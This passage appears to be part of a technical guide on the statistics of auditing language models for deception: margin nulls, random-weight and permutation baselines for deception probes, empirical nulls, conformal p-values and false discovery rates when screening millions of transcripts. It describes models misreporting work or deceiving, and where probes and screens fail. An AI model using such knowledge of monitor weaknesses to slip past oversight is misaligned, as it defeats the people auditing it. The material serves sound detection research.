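When the item is a prompt, the auditor usually runs it many times under two conditions and compares how often the model misbehaves. For example, one version might mention that the company will audit the conversation while the other doesn't. The usual null is that the two rates are equal.

Suppose the model misreports its work in 400 of 20,000 runs under one condition (2.0%) and in 500 of 20,000 under the other (2.5%). The standard error of the difference is

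√[0.020 × 0.980 / 20,000 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 20,000] ≈ 0.00148

or 0.148 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.5 points is 3.4 standard errors (*z* ≈ 3.4), which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0007. That is low enough to pass Bonferroni at 0.05 even if the auditor tested 60 prompts.

The auditor can be confident that the rates differ, but the reason may be trivial. Mentioning an audit makes the prompt a sentence longer and more formal, and either change might move the rate by half a point. Almost any change of wording has some effect, so with enough samples the auditor will reject equality for nearly every prompt. With 2,000 runs per condition, the same two rates would give a *z* of 1.1, and with 200,000 they would give 10.7.

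An alternative is a margin null, which is that the rates differ by no more than some amount *d*. The auditor subtracts the margin before dividing by the standard error:

*z* = (|observed difference| − *d*) / standard error

With a margin of 1 percentage point, the example gives a *z* of (0.5 − 1.0) / 0.148, or about −3.4. The auditor doesn't reject the null and has good evidence that the true difference is less than a point. If the rates were 2.0% and 3.5%, *z* would be about 3.1 and the auditor would treat the prompt as a lead.

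The auditor should set the margin before seeing the results. One way to choose it is to measure how much the rate changes between harmless rewordings of the same condition. If rewordings typically shift the rate by 0.1 percentage points, a margin of 0.2 would be reasonable, and the difference of 0.5 would then have a *z* of 2.0. A wide margin is not always cautious. With a margin of 1 point, the auditor would dismiss a true rise of half a point, which means 5,000 more misreports over a million conversations.

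The scoring method can create differences too. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical model outputs with different AI judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Both conditions therefore need the same judge with the same settings, or the choice of judge could produce a difference larger than any plausible margin.

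When comparing two models, a researcher can set the margin by measuring the effect of a harmless change to the model. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and their judge then classed 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A researcher who trains a model on harmful data and finds a rate of 6% can therefore reject the null hypothesis that the model never misbehaves, but not the null hypothesis that it misbehaves no more than after harmless training.

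### Neurons and features

Suppose a feature inside the model tends to be more active in transcripts labelled deceptive. The simplest null is that its activity is not associated with the label. If most of the deceptive transcripts concern refunds, the auditor could correctly reject this null for a feature that merely responds to sums of money.

A stricter null is that the feature has no association with the label given the activity of all other features. Auditors can test this with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. The money feature would then be a lead only if it carried information about deception that the other features lacked.

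The auditor can also test the null hypothesis that the association is no stronger than in the same network with random weights. Rejecting it is evidence that the association comes from something the model learned in training.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue for testing findings about a network's internals against nulls like this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, with no correction for multiple comparisons, they found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

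Méloux and colleagues produced the same effect with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether components of its activity in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. They deliberately applied no correction, and they expect Bonferroni or BH to remove these results.

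A correction does not help when the association is real but has nothing to do with training. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can use that information to do much better than guessing. To deal with this, Méloux and colleagues propose the following test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well it does, for example a probe's accuracy.
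2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the same method again and record the result. Repeat this *B* times.
3. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of random networks that did at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the draws, which keeps the p-value valid for any *B*. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

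They tried this on three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's representations. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

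The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it read their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word representations and had random weights only in the later layers. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. By the final layers, the gap between the trained and random networks was about 25 standard deviations, so training had clearly added something in this case.

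The sentiment result shows that "better than guessing" was too easy a test. The same could be true for a deception probe, since deceptive and honest transcripts often use different words. BERT may still have a learned representation of sentiment, because failing to reject a null is weak evidence that the null is true, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

Testing thousands of features this way is harder, because neuron 512 in the trained network has no counterpart in a random one. The auditor can instead compare each feature with the strongest association found anywhere in each random network. A feature with a stronger association than that in all 100 random networks has a p-value of 0.0099, already corrected for testing many features. Without that correction, 0.0099 is still the smallest possible p-value, so with 10,000 features and BH at 0.1, about 990 features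 would have to reach it before BH selected any.

A feature with a convincing description, such as "active when the assistant conceals a mistake", still needs to be tested. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on versions with random weights. An AI model described a sample of the features, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. But features in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

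Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Autoencoders with components tied to random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A readable description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model computes, and the auditor still has to test the feature's association with deception directly.

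### Shuffling labels within topic and prompt type

An auditor can test the null of no association with the label using a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and leaves the network unchanged. The auditor measures how strongly the feature's activity is associated with the labels "deceptive" and "honest", then shuffles the labels at random many times, measuring the association after each shuffle. The p-value comes from the same formula, with shuffles in place of random networks.

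The test is valid only if the labels are exchangeable when the null is true. *Multi-level block permutation* explains that data are exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Labels from different topics usually aren't exchangeable. Suppose an auditor has 100 refund transcripts, of which 50 are deceptive, and 100 recipe transcripts, of which 5 are. The money feature is active in every refund transcript and in no recipe transcript, so deception is 45 percentage points more common when the feature is active.

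If the auditor shuffles all 200 labels together, the difference will typically be within about 6 points of zero. A difference of 45 points would almost never occur, so the feature looks like an excellent deception detector. If the auditor instead shuffles labels only within each topic, refunds or recipes, every shuffle gives a difference of exactly 45 points and the p-value is 1. This is the right result because the feature doesn't separate deceptive transcripts from honest ones within either topic.

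*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) demonstrates the same effect with simulated medical data. In one simulation, a classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.75 even though the disease had no effect on the measurements. The classifier had learned to recognise a confounder, a characteristic such as sex that was related to both the disease and the measurements. Shuffling the disease labels within each level of the confounder produced similar AUROCs, and the p-value was 0.59. In another simulation, the disease did affect the measurements. The AUROCs with shuffled labels were close to 0.9, but the AUROC with the real labels was about 0.98, and the p-value was below 0.0001. The method can therefore still detect a real signal when there is a strong confounder.

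Chaibub Neto also proposed using the average of the shuffled results to measure the confounder's contribution. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) shows that this average is biased because it still includes some of the label's own effect.

Prompt type can be a stronger confounder than topic. Many datasets for training lie detectors use one system prompt to get honest answers and another to get lies, so the prompt alone reveals the label. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes and one of their own on Llama 3.3 70B. They first placed true answers after a standard assistant prompt and false ones after a persona prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," then placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt.

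| Probe | AUROC, different prompts | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney, follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy, trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two fell below chance, while the Cundy probe, which was trained on data with matched prompts, hardly changed. Reliance on the system prompt probably explains only part of the drop. With a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is also less likely and disobeys the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues found that most of the existing probes scored obedient responses as more honest.

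If the prompt type determines the label, shuffling labels within each prompt type cannot separate the effect of deception from the effect of the prompt. Each group contains only one label, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is always 1. The auditor has to collect new data that includes both honest and deceptive answers to the same type of prompt.

### Theoretical, permutation and empirical nulls

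After choosing a null hypothesis, the auditor can work out the scores it implies in several ways. A theoretical null comes from mathematics, such as the standard normal curve for the difference between two rates. A permutation null comes from shuffling the data, which avoids that approximation. *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (Efron, 2004) shows that both can be too narrow and proposes an empirical null, estimated from the screen's own scores.

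To see how shuffling can fail, suppose an auditor compares two versions of a model on thousands of prompts. The new version ran with a slightly different system prompt, which harmlessly and randomly raised the rate of flagged answers on some prompts and lowered it on others. Shuffling the version labels within each prompt averages these shifts away, but they remain in the real comparison. If the shifts vary as much as the sampling error does, the real *z*-values will spread about 1.4 times as widely as the permutation null. By Efron's criterion, such shifts count as noise if they would come out differently when someone repeated the study.

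Efron's method assumes that the great majority of items are innocent, so that the middle of the histogram consists almost entirely of innocent scores. It has four steps:

1. Convert each p-value to a *z*-value, the point on the standard normal curve with that p-value. The scores of the million transcripts are already on this scale.
2. Plot a histogram of the *z*-values and fit a smooth curve *f*(*z*) to it.
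3. Find the peak of the curve, δ₀. This is the centre of the empirical null.
4. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the curve bends at the peak. The width of the empirical null is σ₀ = [−(log *f*)″(δ₀)]^(−1/2).

The last step works because the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, −(*z* − δ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, with second derivative −1/σ². The number of items and the innocent fraction affect only the constant, so the auditor doesn't need to know the base rate. The auditor then recalculates each p-value from (*z* − δ₀)/σ₀.

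Efron used the peak because real effects distort measures based on the whole histogram. His main example tested whether each of six HIV drugs was linked to mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus, 444 tests in all. The peak gave a centre of −0.35 and a width of 1.20, while percentiles gave a width of 1.47. Shuffling the patients' records gave a width of 0.965, even further from the histogram's than the theoretical value of 1. Efron's cut-off selected 53 drug–site pairs with the theoretical null and 35 with the empirical one.

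A second example compared 3,226 genes in two types of breast cancer, and its histogram had a width of 1.58. BH at 0.05 selected 24 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null. Efron had a separate reason to distrust the theoretical null here, because measurements from different patients were correlated when they should not have been.

An error of this kind does even more damage when deception is rare. Suppose the innocent scores among the million transcripts have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. At the cut-off of 4.5, the number of false leads rises from about 3 to about 88 while the number of true leads stays at 31, so the share of leads that are false rises from 10% to 74%.

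BH then makes things worse. The extra false leads look like discoveries, so BH loosens the cut-off to admit more:

| Null used for BH at 0.1 | Actual width | Score cut-off | True leads | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Width 1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 62 | 1,040 |
| Width 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, 94% of the leads are false, although the screen is supposed to limit false leads to 10%. The third row is correct, but it shows that a detector whose scores vary this much among innocent transcripts can find very few deceptive ones at that limit.

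An auditor who looks at the histogram would almost certainly notice a discrepancy this large, because about 96,000 transcripts would score more than 2 points from the centre instead of 46,000. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) worked out when an auditor can safely correct for it using the same data. If the innocent scores follow a normal curve with unknown centre and width, a procedure can do about as well as BH with the true null only when the number of real cases is well below *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of tests. For a million transcripts, *n*/log *n* is about 72,000, so 100 deceptive ones cause no difficulty. Roquain and Verzelen warn against using empirical nulls blindly when around 10% of items are real cases.

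Assuming a normal curve is a bigger concern in a mass screen. Efron estimated the width from *z*-values within 1.5 of the peak, but the leads are at 4.5 and above, so the auditor has to assume the curve stays normal that far out. The 10,000 fiction transcripts would increase the fitted width only from 1 to about 1.003, and nearly all of their 62 false leads would remain. An empirical null can correct for variation that affects most transcripts, but not for a small group of unusual ones.

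### Widespread mild deception

An empirical null treats common behavior as innocent, so it could hide deception that is mild but widespread. Suppose the model is mildly deceptive in 30% of transcripts, and this raises their scores by 1.5 on average. The peak of the histogram would move to about 0.25 and its width would increase to about 1.21. The auditor could not distinguish these changes from harmless variation using the histogram alone. Correcting for them would remove the mild deception from the list of leads, along with most of the severe deception.

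Efron accepts that an empirical null can absorb real effects. In the HIV data, about 39% of the drug–site pairs appeared to have some effect, but many of the effects were small. He argues that a screen is meant to pick out a few cases worth investigating. An auditor could not review 300,000 mildly misleading transcripts and could reasonably leave them off the list of leads, but would still want to know that they exist.

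Deception in about 30% of transcripts is easy to find without a screen, because reviewers who read 100 transcripts chosen at random will see about 30 misleading ones. If they find none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. Efron calculated that real cases making up 5% of items can widen the centre of the histogram by no more than about 2%, so a histogram that is 20% too wide must then have some other cause. This check depends on reviewers recognising mild deception.

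## Turning detector scores into p-values with a reference set

An auditor with a large reference set of innocent transcripts doesn't have to assume that innocent scores follow a normal curve, as an empirical null does. The auditor runs the detector on the reference set and counts how many innocent transcripts score at least as high as the one being tested. If the reference set contains *n* transcripts, the conformal p-value is

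*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

For example, if 2 of 99 reference transcripts score at least as high as a new transcript, its p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

### Why it works for any detector

The p-value is valid if innocent test transcripts are exchangeable with the reference transcripts, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. If the new transcript in the example is innocent, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 exchangeable scores. Its p-value is 0.03 or less only if it ranks in the top three, which has a probability of 3%. Ties can only make the p-value larger.

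This argument holds however the detector works. Even a detector that gave random scores would have valid p-values, though it would find nothing. But if the auditor trains the detector on the reference transcripts, it might give them lower scores than new innocent transcripts, which would make the p-values too small. To avoid this, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) split their innocent data in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, training the detector on one part and using the other as the reference set. They also proved that BH still controls the FDR when all the p-values come from one shared reference set, as long as the innocent test items are independent.

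### How large the reference set must be

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), however suspicious the transcript. BH at level *q* selects *k* leads from *m* transcripts only if their p-values are at most *kq*/*m*, so it can do this only if

*n* + 1 ≥ *m* / (*kq*)

With a known innocent curve, BH at 0.1 selected about 34 of the million transcripts. To produce a list of that length from conformal p-values, the auditor needs at least 1,000,000 / (34 × 0.1), or about 300,000, reference transcripts. The other rules need the following:

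| Rule | Leads with a known curve | Smallest reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | 9 | 20,000,000 |
| BH, *q* = 0.05 | 25 | 800,000 |
| BH, *q* = 0.1 | 34 | 300,000 |
| BH, *q* = 0.2 | 49 | 100,000 |
| BH, *q* = 0.5 | 110 | 18,000 |

The number of reference transcripts BH needs depends on the base rate rather than the size of the screen. Ten million transcripts with 1,000 deceptive ones would produce ten times as many leads, so BH would still need at least 300,000 reference transcripts, while Bonferroni would need 200 million.

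A better detector can't get around this limit. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 test items, 1,000 reference items and BH at 0.1. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so BH selects either at least ten items or none. If the test items include ten anomalies, a perfect detector finds them all. If they include only five, even a perfect detector finds just 3.1% of them on average, because BH selects them only when enough normal items also score above the whole reference set. With 1,999 reference items, it would find all five.

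A reference set that meets the minimum size can still give poor results. With 300,000 reference transcripts, BH selects something from the million only if at least 34 of them score above nearly every innocent transcript in the reference set, and usually above all of them. With the imaginary detector, this happens in about 40% of screens, and BH selects nothing in the rest. The average power is about 14%, compared with 31% when the innocent curve is known.

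Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, found that BH with a reference set begins to match BH with a known curve when the set has roughly *m*/(*kq*) examples. They also proved that no procedure can match BH with a known curve for every kind of data when the reference set is much smaller than the number of tests. One of their examples is a search for faint galaxies that used about 3.3 million tests and a reference set of about the same size. The astronomers tested bright peaks in their images and built the reference set by inverting the dark dips in the same images. Transcripts have no equivalent of these dips, so auditors have to find innocent examples some other way.

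An auditor with a small reference set can limit screening to a group of transcripts where deception is more common. Suppose again that 10,000 of the million transcripts contain a tool error, and that these include 50 of the 100 deceptive ones. BH at 0.1 on this group would select about 37 deceptive transcripts and four innocent ones. It would require a reference set of at least about 2,400 transcripts, all of which must also contain tool errors. This finds more deception than screening all million transcripts, but it misses the 50 deceptive ones without a tool error.

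### Unlucky reference sets

The guarantee for conformal p-values is an average over possible reference sets, but the auditor has only one. If unusually few of its innocent transcripts score highly, every p-value in the screen will be too small. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the false-positive rate at a cut-off *a* is about 1/√(*na*), where *na* is the number of reference scores expected to exceed the cut-off. With 300,000 reference transcripts and BH at 0.1, *na* is about 1, so the spread is about as large as the false-positive rate. With 3 million, the spread is about a third of the rate.

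In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, with 1,000 reference items, BH kept the average FDR within its 10% limit, but 31% of the reference sets gave an FDR above that limit. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values, valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. These raise the smallest possible p-value from about 1/*n* to about 4.6/*n*, so an auditor who wanted 34 leads would need about 1.4 million reference transcripts instead of 300,000. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulation, the stricter p-values lowered power from 56% to 0.1% with 1,000 reference items, and from 61% to 48% with 5,000.

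Even with an ideal reference set, the share of false leads varies from screen to screen. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on this share that hold at all cut-offs at once, so an auditor could use them to compare a short list of leads with a longer one.

### Tied scores from language-model judges

Many screens use a language model as the detector and ask it to rate each transcript, for example from 0 to 10. Suppose the model gives a 10 to every deceptive transcript and to only 1 in 1,000 innocent ones. A score of 10 then has a p-value of about 0.001, and a larger reference set won't make it smaller. BH at 0.1 would accept that p-value only if at least 10,000 of the million transcripts scored 10. Only about 1,100 do, so BH selects nothing. For BH at 0.1 to select the transcripts that scored 10, no more than about 11 in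 a million innocent transcripts could get that score.

A judge that answers only yes or no produces the most ties. The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) picks one of three kinds of deception or "none", and the researchers count any of the three as deceptive. In a mass screen, every transcript it flagged would have the same p-value, equal to the judge's false-positive rate. The monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared with their probes gave scores from 0 to 100. A finer scale would help only if the scores separated the most suspicious transcripts, and many transcripts would still tie if the judge gave mostly round numbers.

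Auditors can break ties at random, which keeps the p-values valid. But with about 1,000 innocent and 100 deceptive transcripts tied at 10, most of the transcripts this ranks highest would be innocent. Auditors would do better to use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. If one transcript has a 95% chance of a 10 and another has a 60% chance, the auditor can rank the first higher even though both would usually get a 10.

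A related task provides some evidence for this. *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used conformal p-values to select correct model answers. At a target FDR of 7%, power was over 50% with confidence scores calculated from the model's output probabilities, compared with about 25% when the model stated its confidence in words.

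### Deceptive transcripts in the reference set

Ordinary traffic is the easiest source of 300,000 reference transcripts, since nearly all of it is innocent. But if the auditor draws them at random from the same traffic as the test transcripts, both sets will have the same mixture of innocent and deceptive scores. No test transcript will then differ systematically from the reference set, so BH at 0.1 will select something in at most one screen in ten, however good the detector is.

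At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this reference set would contain about 30 deceptive transcripts. About nine of them would score above 4.5, compared with one innocent transcript. The contamination would be tiny overall, but deceptive transcripts would account for most of the scores above 4.5, which is the part of the tail that matters.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that contamination makes p-values too large when outliers tend to score higher than innocent items. This reduces power but doesn't cause extra false positives. If the outliers score lower, the false-positive rate can rise above its limit. With so little contamination, however, their formula limits the increase to one ten-thousandth of the intended rate.

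Their solution, Label-Trim, uses a small number of human labels:

1. Score the reference items and sort them.
2. Have people label the highest-scoring items, as many as the budget allows.
3. Remove the items that they label as outliers, but keep the innocent ones.
4. Calculate the p-values from the remaining reference set.

Keeping the innocent transcripts in the third step is essential, because discarding all the highest-scoring transcripts would remove the evidence that innocent ones sometimes score that high. The p-values would then be too small.

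Bashari and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of tables, including credit-card transactions, and six of images. They used 50 labels in the main comparison. These are the averages for the image datasets at a target false-positive rate of 1%, with power relative to using the contaminated set as it is:

| Reference set | False positives, 1% contaminated | False positives, 5% contaminated | Relative power, 1% contaminated | Relative power, 5% contaminated |
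|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Top scores removed without labels | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Innocent items among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Perfectly clean | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

With 1% contamination in the reference set, Label-Trim did as well as a perfectly clean set. Removing the top scores without labels gave more power only because it exceeded the false-positive limit. Labelling 50 random items produced a clean set that was far too small, because its smallest possible p-value was about 0.02.

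Fifty labels should also be enough for the 300,000 reference transcripts. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring transcripts, those above about 3.7, would identify about 18 deceptive ones. Removing them would leave none near the cut-off of 4.5. Bashari and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it allows at most α(*n* + 1) labels, where α is the false-positive rate, and here that is only one label. But if the labels are correct, every innocent score stays in the reference set, and the few deceptive transcripts left at lower scores can make a p-value at most 0.01% smaller than a clean set would.

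The labels might be wrong, though. If a reviewer mistakes the highest-scoring innocent transcript for a deceptive one and removes it from the reference set, the false-positive rate at the smallest possible p-value doubles on average. Hopkins and colleagues' reviewing model changed about a quarter of their initial lie labels, so one mistake among 50 labels is quite likely. A larger reference set would make each mistake matter less.

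### When the test material differs from the reference set

An auditor could avoid contamination by building the reference set from transcripts of a controlled test suite, where the model had no reason to deceive. But those transcripts would probably differ from real traffic in length, topic and style, so innocent transcripts from the two sources would not be exchangeable. The same problem arises if the reference set comes from an older version of the model.

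A reference set can be misleading just because its examples are shorter than the outputs being screened. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the long agent runs of the BashArena benchmark, they had to ask the model specifically about a "hidden side task", because less specific questions produced false positives. A reference set of short conversations would not have shown how high those innocent runs could score.

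Suppose that the innocent transcripts among the million screened score half a standard deviation higher than those in a very large reference set. BH at 0.1 would then select about 150 innocent transcripts and 46 deceptive ones, so 77% of the leads would be false.

The auditor can check for this by comparing the two sets at a less extreme score. If the two sets match, about 10,000 of the million test transcripts (1%) should score above the reference set's 99th percentile, and 100 deceptive transcripts would barely change that count. If innocent scores had risen by half a standard deviation, the count would be about 34,000. If the reference set lacked the 10,000 high-scoring fiction transcripts from the earlier example, it would be nearly 14,000. A smaller group of unusual transcripts could still go unnoticed and produce many of the leads.

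One remedy is to give each kind of transcript its own reference set, but each set must then meet the minimum size. If 3,000 of the 300,000 reference transcripts are fiction, no fiction transcript can have a p-value below 1/3,001. That is too large for BH to include a fiction transcript in a list of 34 leads, even a blatantly deceptive one.

The auditor can also keep one reference set and weight it to match the test material. A transcript's weight, *w*, is how many times more common its kind is in the test material than in the reference set. The p-value becomes

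*p* = (*w* + total weight of reference transcripts scoring at least as high) / (*w* + total weight of all reference transcripts)

where the *w* in the formula is the weight of the transcript being tested. If long agent runs make up 10% of the test material but only 1% of the reference set, each has a weight of 10. With 300,000 reference transcripts, the smallest possible p-value for a long run is then about 1/30,000, and BH at 0.1 can select one only if the list has at least 333 leads. Weighting can't help at all with a kind of transcript that is missing from the reference set.

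Hennhöfer and Preisach also point out that the usual proof for BH doesn't cover weighted p-values. A more complicated selection procedure does guarantee a limit on the FDR, but the guarantee assumes the weights are correct. If the weights could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the guaranteed limit would rise from 10% to about 22%.

### Results on language-model outputs

Most experiments that combine conformal p-values with BH on language-model outputs are designed to select good outputs rather than suspicious ones. The null hypothesis is that an output is wrong, and the reference set consists of outputs known to be wrong. A small p-value means the model's confidence in an output was higher than its confidence in nearly all the wrong ones.

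In an early example, *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) selected answers to questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA, and machine-written reports on chest X-rays. For each task, they trained a predictor of whether an output was good, using features such as how closely 20 answers to the same question agreed. They had between 100 and 2,000 labelled examples, kept 30% of them for calculating p-values, and selected from 500 new outputs at a time.

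Over 500 repetitions, the average FDR stayed within the target. On TriviaQA with a target of 5%, the method selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. Gui and colleagues also tried selecting answers by the model's own estimate of the probability that they were correct, for instance accepting those at 95% or higher when the target was 5%. With this approach, the FDR exceeded the target and fewer correct answers were selected.

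Huang and colleagues used a similar method, Conformal Labeling, to decide which AI-generated labels people could accept without checking. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Some of their results were:

| Dataset | Model | Answers that were wrong | Target FDR | Achieved FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 28.9% | 10% | 9.9% | 69% |
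| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 18.2% | 10% | 10.0% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.2% | 5% | 4.9% | 87% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 11.0% | 5% | 5.0% | 68% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.4% | 5% | 4.8% | 0.01% |

The achieved FDR was close to the target in all five cases, but power ranged from 88% to almost zero. In the last row, the confidence scores evidently did not help identify correct answers.

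These results depend on an adjustment to BH that, like Storey's method, loosens the cut-off to match the estimated share of true nulls. Huang and colleagues estimated that share from labelled examples instead of from the p-values. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the adjustment raised power from 0.09% to 94%, while the FDR rose from 1% to 8%. A screen for rare deception would again gain almost nothing from this adjustment.

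### Selecting suspicious outputs instead

When most outputs are correct, the list of selected outputs is long and the reference set can be small. To select 250 of 500 answers at an FDR of 5%, an auditor needs a reference set of at least 500 / (250 × 0.05) − 1 = 39 wrong answers. This is why Gui and colleagues could use only a few hundred labelled examples. In a search for rare deception, the list is short and the minimum reference set is in the hundreds of thousands. However, the null hypothesis in that search is that a transcript is innocent, so the reference set is made up of innocent transcripts, which are much easier to find than deceptive ones.

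The auditor can't avoid this by certifying honest transcripts and treating the rest as suspicious. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is deceptive, certifying every transcript as honest gives a list that is 99.99% honest. An FDR limit of 10%, or even 1%, would therefore let the auditor certify them all.

Setting the cut-off directly from labelled examples would also require a lot of labelling. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) does this to select correct answers. It chooses the loosest cut-off at which the number of accepted errors in a labelled sample is at least one less than the target error rate times the number of accepted answers. If an auditor used the same rule to select deceptive transcripts with a target of 10%, at least ten deceptive transcripts in the labelled sample would have to score above the cut-off. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, people would have to label about 100,000 randomly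 chosen transcripts to find ten, even with a perfect detector.

In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) looked for suspicious outputs using a reference set of prompts for which at least 18 of a model's 20 sampled answers were close to the correct one. For each new prompt, they calculated a conformal p-value from each of several measures of uncertainty, such as how much the answers differed in meaning. They flagged the prompt if any p-value fell below a cut-off corrected for the number of measures.

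This limits the chance of flagging any one good prompt, set at 10% in the main comparison, but it doesn't limit the share of flagged prompts that are good. To control the FDR, an auditor would have to combine the measures into one p-value per transcript and then run BH across all transcripts.

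## Local false discovery rate: the chance that one particular lead is false

BH limits the share of false leads on a whole list, but a reviewer who opens one transcript wants to know the chance that it is innocent. The local false discovery rate, or local FDR, is the probability that an item with a given score is innocent. In the million-transcript screen, BH at 0.1 selects transcripts that score 4.5 or more, and about 10% of them are innocent. But a transcript that scores exactly 4.5 has a 31% chance of being innocent.

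### The two-groups model

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, treats the scores as a mixture of two groups. A fraction π₀ of transcripts is innocent, and their scores follow a curve *f*₀(*z*). The remaining fraction, π₁, is deceptive, and their scores follow a curve *f*₁(*z*). The curve for all transcripts together is

*f*(*z*) = π₀*f*₀(*z*) + π₁*f*₁(*z*)

and Bayes' rule gives the share of this curve that comes from innocent transcripts:

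local FDR(*z*) = π₀*f*₀(*z*) / *f*(*z*)

Of the million transcripts, an average of about 1.6 innocent and 3.5 deceptive ones score between 4.45 and 4.55. The local FDR near 4.5 is therefore 1.6 divided by 5.1, or 31%. The table compares the local FDR at each score with the share of innocent transcripts among all those with that score or higher.

| Score | Local FDR at this score | False share at or above this score |
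|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 96% | 77% |
| 4.0 | 77% | 39% |
| 4.3 | 50% | 18% |
| 4.5 | 31% | 10% |
| 5.0 | 6% | 2% |
| 5.5 | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The right-hand column is the average local FDR of the transcripts at or above the score, since adding up every lead's chance of being innocent gives the expected number of false leads, and dividing by the number of leads gives the false share. About 34 transcripts score above 4.5. About 18 of them score below 5, and 17% of those are innocent. Fewer than 2% of the other 16 are innocent, which brings the average down to 10%.

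Real data show the same spread. *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) compared the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. The 25 genes with the most negative scores had an FDR of 10.5% as a group, but their local FDRs ranged from 20% at the cut-off to 1% at more negative scores.

Statistical software often reports a q-value for each item, which is the lowest FDR level at which BH (or Storey's version of it) would select that item. A q-value describes the whole list down to that item, but it is easy to mistake for the item's own chance of being false. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) simulated 3,000 tests, 150 of them with real effects. Among items with a q-value of 25%, about half had no real effect. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) repeated Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations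 at an FDR of 5% and found that the last item selected was false more than 30% of the time in some settings.

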